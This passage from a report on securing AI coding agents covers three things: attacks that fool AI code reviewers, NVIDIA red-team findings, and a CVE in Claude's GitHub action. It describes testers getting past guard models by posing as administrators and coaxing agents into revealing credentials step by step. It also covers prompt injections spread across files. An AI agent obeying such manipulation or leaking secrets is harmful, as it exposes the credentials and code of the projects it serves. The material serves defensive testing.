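These fixes are incomplete, like those in the previous section, but here the attacker leaves them incomplete on purpose. Hiding the description wouldn't stop the version of the attack that changes only code. Giving the attacker a verdict without an explanation reduced its success rate against Sonnet 5 from 20.8% to 11.9%, but honest contributors need the explanation to fix their mistakes.

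Gong and colleagues then tried stronger review methods on the 33 attacks that had fooled Sonnet 5. When told to check whether the change removed the root cause, the reviewer caught 23, at a total cost of $52 compared with $12 for ordinary review. When it ran a proof of concept, it caught 29. A team reviewing an agent's fix often has a proof of concept, but usually nobody has one for a stranger's pull request. With every method, the reviewer rejected none of the projects' genuine fixes for the same flaws.

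These figures probably overstate the improvement somewhat. The researchers retested only attacks that had succeeded, and an ordinary reviewer might have caught some of those on a second attempt, as happened when Alexopoulos and colleagues repeated their reviews.

### Four recurring failures

Companies that attack their own agents have found many of the same weaknesses. In July 2026, NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* described what the chipmaker's AI Red Team had learned from six months of tests. A red team is a group that attacks a system with its owner's permission. When an agent proved exploitable, the team usually found one or more of four failures:

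| Failure | What it let the testers do | NVIDIA's advice |
|---|---|---|
| No control over who could use the agent | Misuse other people's credentials | Admit only authorised users, and give the agent no more access than the user has |
| Tools that could run any code | Run their own commands in the agent's environment | Avoid shells where possible, and otherwise allow only a few commands in isolation |
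| No limits on outgoing connections | Send data out, or connect directly to the environment | Block every destination that the task doesn't need |
| Secrets stored in plain text | Get the agent to reveal them | Keep secrets in a separate manager, and issue short-lived tokens |

Fixing one failure doesn't make up for the others. Network limits slowed the testers by making them do everything through the agent, but the testers could still often persuade it to reveal credentials in the chat. A pipeline agent that posts public comments could similarly leak credentials in those comments.

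NVIDIA is sceptical of guard models. Coding agents routinely run tests and install packages, so a guard tends to allow those actions, even though either can run an attacker's code. The testers also got past guards and written rules by posing as administrators, or by leading the agent towards a secret in small steps. A guard may be even less useful for a security agent, whose normal work includes running exploits.

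NVIDIA therefore ranks control over who can use the agent first, followed by sandboxing and network limits. It still sees a role for guards, and recommends recent models for the job because they can be harder to manipulate. Its account gives no success rates, so the results can't be compared directly with the measured error rates of guards such as Claude Code's auto mode. Most of the agents in the account were chat assistants inside companies, where a tester could talk to the agent repeatedly. An outsider who can only open a pull request may have fewer chances.

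### Red teaming before launch

Czarniak wants people to red-team any autonomous scanner that can start sandboxes and run code before a company deploys it. The tests should cover three dangers:

- **Jailbreaks**, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions.
- **Recursive logic loops**, in which an agent keeps repeating a step that can't succeed. A team could test for these by giving the scanner a flaw that can't be exploited and checking that the harness stops it on time.
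- **Complex prompt injections**, such as instructions that an attacker has spread across several files.

A team could add live tests like GitInject's, using a copy of its own workflow and decoy credentials. It should try each attack through every route an outsider can use, from an account with an outsider's permissions. The tests should include attempts to make the agent overlook a flaw as well as to steal something.

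Test results go out of date when the vendor changes the software. According to OSV's *CVE 2026 47751*, an entry in a public vulnerability database, Claude's GitHub action used to load tool settings from an outsider's pull request, which could let the outsider run code and steal secrets. Since version 1.0.74, the action has restored those settings from the project's own branch before Claude Code starts. An update can fix a vulnerability like this or introduce a new one, so teams should repeat their tests after each change to the model, the harness or the workflow.

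The number of runs matters as well. If an attack fails in all of n independent runs, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval that Isbarov and colleagues use is

3.84 ÷ (n + 3.84)

With five runs this gives 43%. A team would need 73 straight failures to bring it down to 5%, and 381 to bring it down to 1%. A live GitInject run typically takes one or two minutes, so 73 runs would take up to about two and a half hours, and the team would also have to pay for the model. That would test only one attack by one route, so a team with limited time may learn more from trying many different attacks a few times each.
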